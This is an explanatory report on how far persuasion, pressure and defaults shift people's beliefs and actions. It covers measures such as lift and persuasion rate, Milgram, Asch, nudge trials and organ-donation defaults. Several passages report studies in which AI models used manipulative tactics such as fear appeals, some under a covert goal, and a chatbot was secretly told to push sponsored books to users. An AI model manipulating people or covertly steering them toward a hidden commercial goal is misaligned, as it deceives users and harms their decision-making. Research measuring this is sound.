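# How far persuasion and manipulation can shift populations, and whether AI can shift them further

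## What counts as success in influencing people

Social influence means changing what other people believe, choose or do. The influencer may be a doctor, an advertiser, a government or, in recent years, a computer program that can hold a conversation. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have measured such influence for about a century, usually one method at a time, such as a reminder card, a new television channel or an order from an authority. Most of this work is meant to find out what share of a population anyone can bring to a chosen response, and by what means.

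Published estimates of how far people can be influenced range from under 1% to well over half, partly because researchers measure different things. Some studies report how many people voted, others how many voted because of a campaign, and others how far opinion moved on a scale. In this report, the *target response* is the belief, choice or action that the influencer wants. A method's *ceiling* is the largest share of a given population in which it can produce that response.

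### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and incentives

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts influence by how it works. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of injury. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

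Ordinary payment fits none of these well. It changes what an option is worth and leaves the person free to refuse. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a survey of evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, covers only messages and leaves out money and coercion. Nudges are also hard to classify. A nudge, such as moving fruit to eye level in a cafeteria, changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open and prices nearly unchanged. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nudging from manipulation. Two years earlier, a team with some of the same members had listed default options and decoys among the mechanisms by which AI persuades.

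Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a popular proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence. That covers misdirection and subliminal advertising, but people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most of us would also call manipulative. Defining manipulation as pressure short of coercion includes nagging but excludes tricks that involve no pressure. Defining it as any influence that does not work through reasons is far too broad, because it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

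People have the same argument about nudges. A surgeon can describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients agree to it more readily when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudging say the surgeon has to choose one description or the other, so choosing deliberately isn't manipulation. The counterargument is that unavoidable influence doesn't justify deliberate influence, just as unavoidable bumping on a crowded train doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

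El-Sayed and colleagues themselves say the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who, to get a client exercising, both cites sound health research and shames the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls the distinction contentious. Writers therefore use "persuasion" differently, and two who agree that AI is persuasive may mean different things. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, explicitly includes deception and the hijacking of attention.

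A person's response doesn't show what kind of influence produced it, since a signature on a petition looks the same whether reasons or guilt led to it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure manipulation separately from its apparent effect. They call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it may reflect both honest and manipulative tactics, and they search the transcripts for manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In conversations about public policy, the AI model used such a tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs, so in that setting the frequency of manipulative tactics was not a good measure of how well the model persuaded people.

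### Level and lift

The simplest measure of success is the *level*, the share of people who give the target response for any reason. In 1924 the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent some Chicago residents a card reminding them to register to vote, and 42% of them registered. That figure alone doesn't measure the card's effect, because 33% of the residents he tracked who got no card also registered.

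The people without a card were a *control group*, people who do not receive the influence under study. When researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the groups differ only by chance in age, opinions and everything else, so a gap larger than chance would produce comes from the influence. The *lift* is the level among people assigned to the influence minus the level in the control group, in percentage points. Gosnell's card had a lift of 9 points.

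A level of 65% can't be ranked against a lift of 2 points, because a level can include people who would have acted anyway. Stanley Milgram's 65%, the share of participants who obeyed orders to give what they believed were severe electric shocks, is a level. The 69.1% of frequent customers who bought something from a women's clothing retailer after it sent them 17 catalogues is also a level. Among similar customers who got 12 catalogues, 66.8% bought something. The lift from the extra catalogues was therefore 2.3 points, and nearly everyone in the 69.1% would have bought without them. To turn Milgram's 65% into a lift, we would need to know what share of people would give the same shocks without the orders.

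A control group may also receive some persuasion. In the catalogue experiment, the control group still got a dozen catalogues, so the 2.3 points measure only the effect of the extra five. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that already favoured one side, so the results measure what a conversation with AI adds to one-sided text.

A figure's label can hide whether it is a level or a lift. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had frequent e-book readers choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push those titles, 61.2% of participants picked one. They call this level the "persuasion rate". Random picking would have produced about 20%, and 22.4% of people picked a sponsored title from a search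 page that ranked such titles near the top. The lift over that page was 38.8 percentage points, which is still very large by the standards of advertising.

Some researchers, including Akbulut and colleagues, report odds ratios instead. The odds of a response are the number of people who give it divided by the number who do not. If 50% of people give a response, doubling the odds raises that to about 67%, but if 2% do, doubling the odds raises it only to a little under 4%. Readers can't tell from an odds ratio how many people moved unless they also know the percentage in the control group.

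Lift is also a net figure. If a message wins over 8% of an audience and drives away 2% who would otherwise have responded, the lift is 6 points, the same as if it had won over 6% and driven nobody away.

### The persuasion rate

Two things besides the strength of a message affect its lift. One is *exposure*, the share of the population that the message actually reaches; many people throw the leaflet away or do not answer the door. The other is how many people remain to be convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow adjust for both with the persuasion rate, a measure that DellaVigna had introduced with Ethan Kaplan in 2007:

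f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here f is the persuasion rate in per cent. The shares of the treatment and control groups that give the target response are yT and yC, and the shares that receive the message are eT and eC. The share that would give the target response without any message is y0. All the shares are fractions, so 46% is 0.46.

The formula assumes that in any group, a share y0 would respond even without the message. Of the remaining 1 − y0, the message reaches a fraction e and converts a fraction f of those it reaches. The total share that responds is therefore y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's share from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula.

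Suppose that 40% of a control group respond and 46% of a treatment group do. The message reached half of the treatment group and none of the control group, so y0, the share who would respond without the message, is also 40%. The persuasion rate is then f = 100 × 0.06/0.5 × 1/0.6 = 20%. In a treatment group of 1,000 people, 400 would have responded anyway. The message reached half of the other 600, and 60 of those 300, or one in five, responded because of it. A level of 46%, a lift of 6 points and a persuasion rate of 20% all correctly describe this campaign. If the message had reached the whole treatment group, and the people it missed were as persuadable as the rest, the lift would have been 12 points.

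The adjustment can be large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If it reached 10% of voters, and 80% would have voted anyway, its persuasion rate is 50%.

| Influence and target response | Control level | Treatment level | Lift (points) | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder card; registering to vote | 33.0% | 42.0% | 9.0 | 100% | 13.4% |
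| Extra catalogues, frequent customers; buying | 66.8% | 69.1% | 2.3 | assumed 100% | 6.9% |
| Extra catalogues, infrequent customers; buying | 33.9% | 36.7% | 2.8 | assumed 100% | 4.2% |
| Door-to-door canvassing; voting | 44.8% | 47.2% | 2.4 | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Chatbot promotion; choosing a sponsored book | 22.4% | 61.2% | 38.8 | assumed 100% | 50.0% |

The first four rows come from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, and the last applies their formula to the results of Salvi and colleagues, with the search page as the control. Canvassing and catalogues had nearly the same lift, but the canvassers reached only about a quarter of their households, so their persuasion rate is much higher. Of the two catalogue groups, infrequent customers show the larger lift but the smaller persuasion rate, because far more of them were left to persuade. Where nobody knows how many people read the message, DellaVigna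 and Gentzkow assume that everyone did, so the result is a minimum.

They do not regard f as a constant of human nature, because it varies with the quality of the message, the audience's prior beliefs and much else. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, raise the more basic objection that the usual formula does not in general give the persuasion rate of any actual population, because the people a message reaches may differ from the people it misses. They show that this is true even if no message puts anyone off, which leaves only people who would never respond, people who would respond anyway, and people who respond only if the message reaches them.

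Suppose, as an extreme case, that 40% of the control group respond and that a message reaches 10% of the treatment group, all of them people who would not otherwise have responded. If it converts every one, the lift is 10 points and the formula gives 167%, which is impossible for a share. The published version, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, concludes that the common measure often overstates the true rate. When Jun and Lee reanalysed data on the arrival of Fox News, a conservative American television channel, they could place its persuasion rate among voters in general only somewhere between 1% and 99%. Among people who would watch the channel if and only if their cable system carried it, the rate was at least 12%. The persuasion rate is useful for making studies easier to compare, but I would not apply it to people whom the message never reached.

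### Movement along a scale

Opinions come in degrees, so many experimenters ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average change. An average shift of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. If everyone in a group moves from 20 to 30, the average shift is 10 points, but nobody has crossed the midpoint. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, the average shift is the same, but the whole group has changed sides. If a tenth of the group moves from 0 to 100 and the rest stay put, the average shift is again 10 points, and this time 10% have changed sides. Simon compares a shift of about this size to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

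We can tell these cases apart only by looking at individual answers. Akbulut and colleagues count a "flip" when a person starts on the opposite side of 50 from the persuader's goal and ends on the persuader's side. They count movement further in a direction the person already favoured, such as from 60 to 90, as strengthening. Someone who starts at exactly 50 can only count as strengthened.

Other researchers report shifts in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers ordinarily vary. This lets them compare results from a 7-point scale with results from a 100-point one, but it makes the same shift look larger on questions where people mostly agree. A 3-point shift is 0.1 SD if the standard deviation is 30 points, and 0.3 SD if it is 10. Neither SDs nor scale points give the share of people who changed sides.

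### Attitudes, intentions and actions

The last choice is what to count as a response. An attitude is how a person evaluates something, an intention is what they say they will do, and an action is what they do. Some people change their attitude without intending to act, and others intend to act but don't. People can also act without changing their minds. For example, a longtime supporter of a cause may sign its petition simply because someone asked.

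In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured support for a petition, willingness to sign it and actual signing separately. UK adults talked with an AI model that tried to get them to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with one about a neutral topic. Participants rated their support for the petition on a 7-point scale before and after the conversation, then said whether they were willing to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press the button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. In the second of two experiments, support rose by 0.15 SD, measured as the change in each person's rating divided by the standard deviation of the ratings beforehand, and completed signatures rose by 19.7 percentage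 points. These two figures can't be converted into each other, and effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated across the different versions of the conversation.

Actions also differ in how much they require of people. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for a commitment in principle, such as interest in signing a petition anonymously, and separately for money from their bonus. In the bookshop experiment, participants picked a title for free. When Salvi and colleagues then offered them a dollar in place of the book, 30.3% to 38.7% kept the book, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even the real signatures and donations in their study required fairly little of people, and that the results might be different for vaccination or a change of diet.

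All of these measures depend on when they are taken. Most experimenters measure the effect minutes after the attempt to influence people, when it is likely to be near its strongest. *Durability* is the share of the initial effect that remains at a later measurement, so researchers can report it only if they follow up with the participants.

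## Pressure from authorities, groups and direct requests

Unlike a leaflet, an order from a scientist, a roomful of people who all disagree, or a request on the doorstep can influence someone without giving them a new reason, because resisting is uncomfortable. Some of the highest compliance rates in social psychology come from this kind of pressure, mostly in single laboratory sessions.

### Milgram's obedience experiment

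*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first version of Milgram's experiment. He recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he called a study of memory and learning at Yale University. Each man met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a likeable man posing as another volunteer, both of whom worked for Milgram. The participant and the supposed volunteer drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.

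The learner sat strapped into a chair in the next room with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher had a panel of 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts and labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". He tested the learner on pairs of words, and for each wrong answer he had to press the next switch up. The panel buzzed and flashed but delivered no shock. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

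If the teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. The experimenter had no way to punish him, and the teacher kept his $4.50 fee whatever he did.

Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would go to 450 volts. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 who refused to go on, nine gave no shock beyond 315 volts, so most refusals came around the point when the learner protested and then fell silent. Many of those who continued sweated, trembled and stuttered.

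Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. In those versions, 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) obeyed. That average depends on which versions Milgram ran, so the variation between versions is more informative.

| Version | Obeyed | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions, someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
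| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner pounds on the wall (the 1963 version) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| All the teachers are women | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner cries out from the next room (the usual baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
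| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row is close to a control group for the 65% result, which had none. When teachers could choose any level they liked, one in 40 went to 450 volts, compared with 62.5% of those given orders in an otherwise similar set-up. The orders therefore raised the share by about 60 percentage points. Milgram ran his versions one after another over nine months, so this comparison is less rigorous than a randomised experiment, but chance differences between groups of 40 would not produce a gap that wide.

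Smaller differences in the table are less certain, because with 40 people and an obedience rate near 65%, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together and found no reliable effect of the setting, although textbooks often cite the drop in Bridgeport as evidence that Yale's prestige mattered. Eight of the 14 features they examined did have an effect. The largest came from whether the experimenter explicitly ordered the teacher to raise the voltage, followed by whether fellow teachers refused. Fellow teachers who urged the participant on added little to the experimenter's orders.

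Ethical rules now prevent a full repeat, so later researchers stop the procedure early. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud in the version Burger copied. He chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past it continued to the end. In Burger's basic condition, 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. If 79% of those who were ready had continued to the end, about 55% of all participants in that condition would have obeyed fully.

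In Poland, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) gave 80 people a panel with only ten buttons. SPSP, the society whose journal published the study, reports that 90% went to the highest button and calls this similar to Milgram's results. But the 90% is not comparable with the 65% who reached the last switch in Milgram's 1963 experiment, because all 40 men in that experiment went well past the tenth switch.

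### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

The 65% measures willingness to harm people on command only if the participants thought they were causing harm. Milgram wrote that, with few exceptions, they did. The historian Gina Perry and three colleagues disputed this using an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, which Perry had found in his archive. They examined 656 questionnaires that participants had filled in afterwards (Dolan, 2019, *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*). People who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. Perry's team also report in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* that in 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain stopped at lower shocks on average than everyone else.

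Recorded interviews suggest the same. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to what 46 obedient participants told the experimenter straight after their sessions. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that 72% of them said at least once that they had thought the learner wasn't really being harmed.

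Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject this explanation in *True believers*. In their Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they say that participants overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so distressed. They also count 20 replications around the world, some with quite different cover stories. In one, participants obeyed orders to make discouraging remarks to job applicants until the applicants failed a test.

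The two teams disagree about what the same archive shows, and participants' later reports can't settle it, because someone who had just given 30 shocks had a motive to say he never believed they were real, while someone who refused had a motive to say he did. Some participants surely had doubts, so 65% probably overestimates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger under orders. Doubt is a weaker explanation for why obedience fell to 10% when two fellow teachers refused, unless their refusal also made the shocks more believable.

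Researchers also dispute why participants obeyed. Milgram thought that people under orders stop feeling responsible for their actions. A rival account, "engaged followership", is that they cooperate because they believe in the cause, in this case advancing science. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants in the interviews mentioned the importance of the experiment, while almost 60% said they had been following instructions. Grzyb and Doliński, in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), also cite research in which people obeyed just as much when the supposed memory study was a commercial marketing test.

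The original tapes are a further problem for the idea that participants were serving science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 sessions. For every shock, the teacher was supposed to read a question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed this procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, and the experimenter rarely corrected them. Participants who later refused broke it in 30.6% of theirs. The 65% therefore measures how many people kept giving shocks, including many who had largely given up on the memory test.

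### Asch and the unanimous group

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch studied pressure from a group with no authority over the participant. A student sat in a row with several others, all of them actors, and each person said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. The student answered next to last. People who judged the lines alone almost never got it wrong. On most trials the actors all named the same wrong line, and Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials.

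That figure is a share of answers, but it's easy to mistake for a share of people. About a quarter of Asch's participants never went along with the group, and about three quarters conformed at least once, many of them only occasionally. Even Franzen and Mader (2023) write at one point in *The power of social influence* that about a third of Asch's subjects were susceptible. The share who never give in can also differ between studies with almost the same error rate. In a 2019 Bosnian replication, participants erred on 35% of the trials, but only 59% of them conformed at least once (*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 2024).

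Asch's result was on the high side. Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. Their wider review of 133 studies in 17 countries found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries with a more collectivist culture.

Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern with 202 people, mostly students, placing each among five actors. The error rate was 33%, ranging from 10% on one trial to 47% on another, and the harder comparisons included lines of nearly equal length. In a second group, they paid one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and errors fell to 25%. A franc is a small sum, so the result does not show how many people would still follow the group if a mistake were expensive.

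They then asked the same participants five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. The actors answered first, all saying yes in front of some participants and no in front of others. On the union question, 72% of participants said yes after the actors said yes, compared with 29% after the actors said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

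Franzen and Mader call this astonishingly close to their result with the lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 points are the difference between people whom the group pushed in opposite directions. The average effect relative to people under no pressure must be smaller, perhaps about half as large. Richard Crutchfield's 1955 study allows a more direct estimate. He asked whether society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed, and of 50 who first saw a group agree, 58% did, a difference of 39 points. We don't know from either study how many people changed their minds and how many went along to avoid embarrassment, although Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, which makes embarrassment a weaker explanation.

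The group loses much of its power when one other person disagrees with it. When Asch had a single actor give the correct answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. Errors also fell sharply when the actor chose a line that was further off than the majority's, so part of the benefit came from seeing somebody else disagree. Errors rose again when an ally switched to the majority's answers halfway through.

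An ally does not always help people resist so much. In another condition of Burger's obedience study, participants watched one fellow teacher refuse to go on. Of these participants, 63% were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 70% of those who had seen no refusal, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Milgram had used two refusers, who quit later, after the learner had started to protest.

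### Small requests before large ones, and large before small

Most people who want something from others have no authority or group to back them and can only ask. Two well-known techniques try to make people more likely to agree to a request by making a different request first.

The foot-in-the-door technique makes a small request before a larger one. For *Compliance Without Pressure*, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) telephoned Californian housewives and asked each to let five or six men spend two hours going through her cupboards to list her household products. Of the women who got only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap for the same caller three days earlier. The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from what they have done, so a woman who has helped once sees herself as someone who helps.

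The door-in-the-face technique begins with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, followed by a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% said yes. Other students first heard a request to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. All of them refused, and 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini's explanation was that the person asking appears to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to reciprocate.

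These experiments were small, with 24 students in each of Cialdini's groups. In 2021 Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment in Germany with a much larger sample, in *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* Compliance rates were close to the originals, and students who had turned down the extreme request were again the most likely to agree, so the door-in-the-face effect was not just a chance result from one American campus in the 1970s.

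Across many requests, the average effects are much smaller than in these famous cases. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the correlation between either technique and compliance at roughly 0.1. If about half of people would agree anyway, that raises agreement by around ten percentage points. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012) reviewed 35 years of door-in-the-face research and found a reliable effect on whether people said yes, but none on whether they then did what they had agreed to do.

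### A letter about the neighbours

In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested social pressure outside the laboratory, on about 180,000 households in Michigan before a primary election in August 2006. They randomly chose households to receive one of four letters and sent the control group nothing. In Michigan, as in other American states, public records show whether a person voted, though not for whom, so the researchers could count real votes instead of relying on what people said.

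All four letters urged people to vote. One appealed only to civic duty, and another added that researchers would use public records to study turnout. A third listed whether each member of the household had voted in two recent elections. The strongest also listed the neighbours' records and promised to send everyone on the list an updated version after the election.

| Letter | Turnout | Lift (points) |
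|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 29.7% | – |
| Civic duty | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Researchers are watching | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Household's own voting record | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| Household's and neighbours' records | 37.8% | 8.1 |

An increase of 8.1 points is very large for a single letter, and more than four times the increase from the appeal to duty alone. Every letter contained that appeal, so the difference came from the prospect of being seen. Even so, the strongest letter's persuasion rate was only about 11.5%, assuming everybody read it. More than six in ten recipients did not vote, even though the letter said their neighbours would find out.

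### Why the laboratory levels are so high

The letter and the laboratory experiment differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 8 points and 60 to a single cause, but Milgram's own variations isolate one difference, the presence of the authority. When the experimenter gave his instructions and then left the room, staying in contact only by telephone, obedience fell from 62.5% to 22.5%. When he left recorded instructions, it was 37.5%. Milgram later wrote that some participants assured the absent experimenter they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. They found it easier to lie to him than to refuse openly, and lying would have been hard with him standing behind them.

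Time probably matters too, though Milgram never varied it. In his 1963 paper he noted that the conflict arises within minutes, leaving participants little time to reflect, and that the closed setting gives them nobody to talk it over with. Asch's students also had little time, since they had to answer aloud as soon as their turn came. The Michigan voters had days to forget the letter, resent it or ask a neighbour about it.

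Nearly all the laboratory results also concern behavior on a single occasion. A student who named the wrong line had no reason to defend that answer afterwards, and Milgram's participants learned soon after their sessions that the learner was unhurt. Neither experiment measured how long the effect lasted, so we can't infer from Milgram's 65% obedience rate how many people would have come back the next day to do it again. Keeping up that kind of pressure requires keeping the authority close and the target's allies away for much longer than an hour, as captors and some religious groups have tried to do.

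## Defaults and other changes to how choices are presented

An employer or a government can also change which option people end up with, without pressuring them. Whoever designs an enrolment form has to choose a *default*, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Defaults have produced some of the highest rates of uptake in research on influence, in whole countries and for years at a time. They are the best-known kind of nudge, and researchers disagree sharply about how well the other kinds work.

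### Why people keep the default

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people are donors only if they sign up, and 42% chose to be donors. A second group imagined a state where everyone is a donor unless they decline, and 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% said yes.

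Agreement to donate was 40 points higher with the opt-out default than with the opt-in default. It was only 3 points higher with the opt-out default than with a neutral question that had no default, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of these people were willing to donate when they had to choose, and the opt-in default caused most of the 40-point gap by lowering agreement.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, give the usual reasons why people keep a default. Keeping it is less trouble than switching, it looks like a recommendation, and people judge the alternatives against it. That comparison favours the default because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so an alternative looks worse to them than it would to someone choosing afresh.

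Johnson and Goldstein's participants could switch with one click, so effort explains little of the 40-point effect. Outside an experiment, switching may mean finding a form, filling it in and posting it. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* sorts nudges by the mental process they target and lists defaults under effort. It estimates their average effect at 0.58 SD, with a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00.

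### Joining a pension and saving more

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. New employees had previously had to sign up, but the company began enrolling them unless they declined. Participation among recent hires rose from about 37% to about 86%. Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues later put the rise at 48 percentage points among new hires and 11 points across the whole company.

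By the persuasion-rate formula, the default enrolled about three quarters of the new hires who would otherwise have stayed out. The same formula gives 13.4% for Gosnell's reminder card.

Joining a plan doesn't necessarily leave people with more money at retirement, however. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Projecting from employees' first year, as early research did, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but following the money for longer lowered the estimate to 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

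Much of the difference arose because employees who had to sign up themselves caught up over time. Many employees also changed jobs, some before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. The default had increased saving most among people who least wanted to save, and changing jobs gave them an easy chance to spend the money.

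Employees also accepted the automatic increases less often than expected. Earlier research had reported that about 85% accept them when they are the default, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees contributed more on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. Nine firms are a small sample, but even when the economists assumed Vanguard's rates, automatic enrolment and automatic increases together raised saving by only 1.1% of income.

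### Registering as a donor and donating

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four where people had to sign up as organ donors, an average of about 15% had done so. In the seven that presumed consent, an average of 98% had not opted out. The Netherlands, which had 15.8 million inhabitants, tried to persuade people to register by sending more than 12 million letters, but the share of donors did not change.

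The 98% includes everybody who never objected, whether they approved, had no opinion or had never heard of the rule. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of actual deceased donors by 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. That increase would save many lives, but it is far smaller than the difference in consent rates, and the estimate comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways.

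Researchers have since followed countries that changed their law. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) examined Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Donation was already rising by about 2.7% a year, and switching to an opt-out default did not add to that trend. Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

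*Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* reports that donation rates in Argentina and Wales were substantially higher after the switch to opt-out than a weighted blend of countries that kept opt-in would predict. Güntürkün and colleagues also found an increase in Wales, and the margin of error around their average includes the 16% that Johnson and Goldstein estimated. A moderate benefit in some countries is therefore still plausible, though it would be far smaller than the gap in registration.

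Under an opt-out rule for organ donation, a dead person's silence is weak evidence of what they wanted, and doctors usually still ask the family. All six countries that Güntürkün and colleagues studied let relatives refuse when they first adopted the rule. In New England, where people sign up as donors, Kessler and Roth (2025) report that hospitals recovered organs from suitable potential donors 32 to 44 percentage points more often when the person had registered. Some of that gap may be because registered donors tend to have willing families. Still, registering gives relatives and doctors clearer evidence of the person's wishes than a default does.

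In England, changing the law made little difference at this stage. In 2017, under opt-in, the consent rate for donation was 63%, according to *Why did England change its law on deceased organ donation in 2019?*. After presumed consent began in May 2020, the rate was 61%, significantly below what was anticipated in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* (2023). The change took effect during the first COVID lockdown, which may also have affected the rate. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review more favourable to presumed consent, also treats it as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs.

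Güntürkün and colleagues also found that donations from living people, mostly of a kidney, fell by 29% in the countries that switched. Three of the six switched in 2020 or 2021, so the pandemic may explain part of the fall if it disrupted surgery more there than elsewhere. But in the researchers' surveys and experiments, people under an opt-out rule were more likely to believe that there were already enough organs. They were also less willing to give an organ to a friend or stranger, though the rule had less effect on their willingness to give to close relatives.

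### Government trials and published trials

Most nudges are smaller changes than a new default, such as reminders, simpler letters, or a sentence about what other people do. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that test such changes for American federal agencies and city governments. They compared 126 randomised trials from these records, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up of the intended behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the government ones. Neither figure covers defaults, which they left out because the units had tested them in only one trial.

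The published trials were much smaller. The median nudge in them went to 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. Small trials have low *statistical power*, which means they will probably miss an effect unless it is large. The typical published trial had an 80% chance of detecting a nudge's effect if the effect was 6.3 percentage points, while the typical government trial had the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 points.

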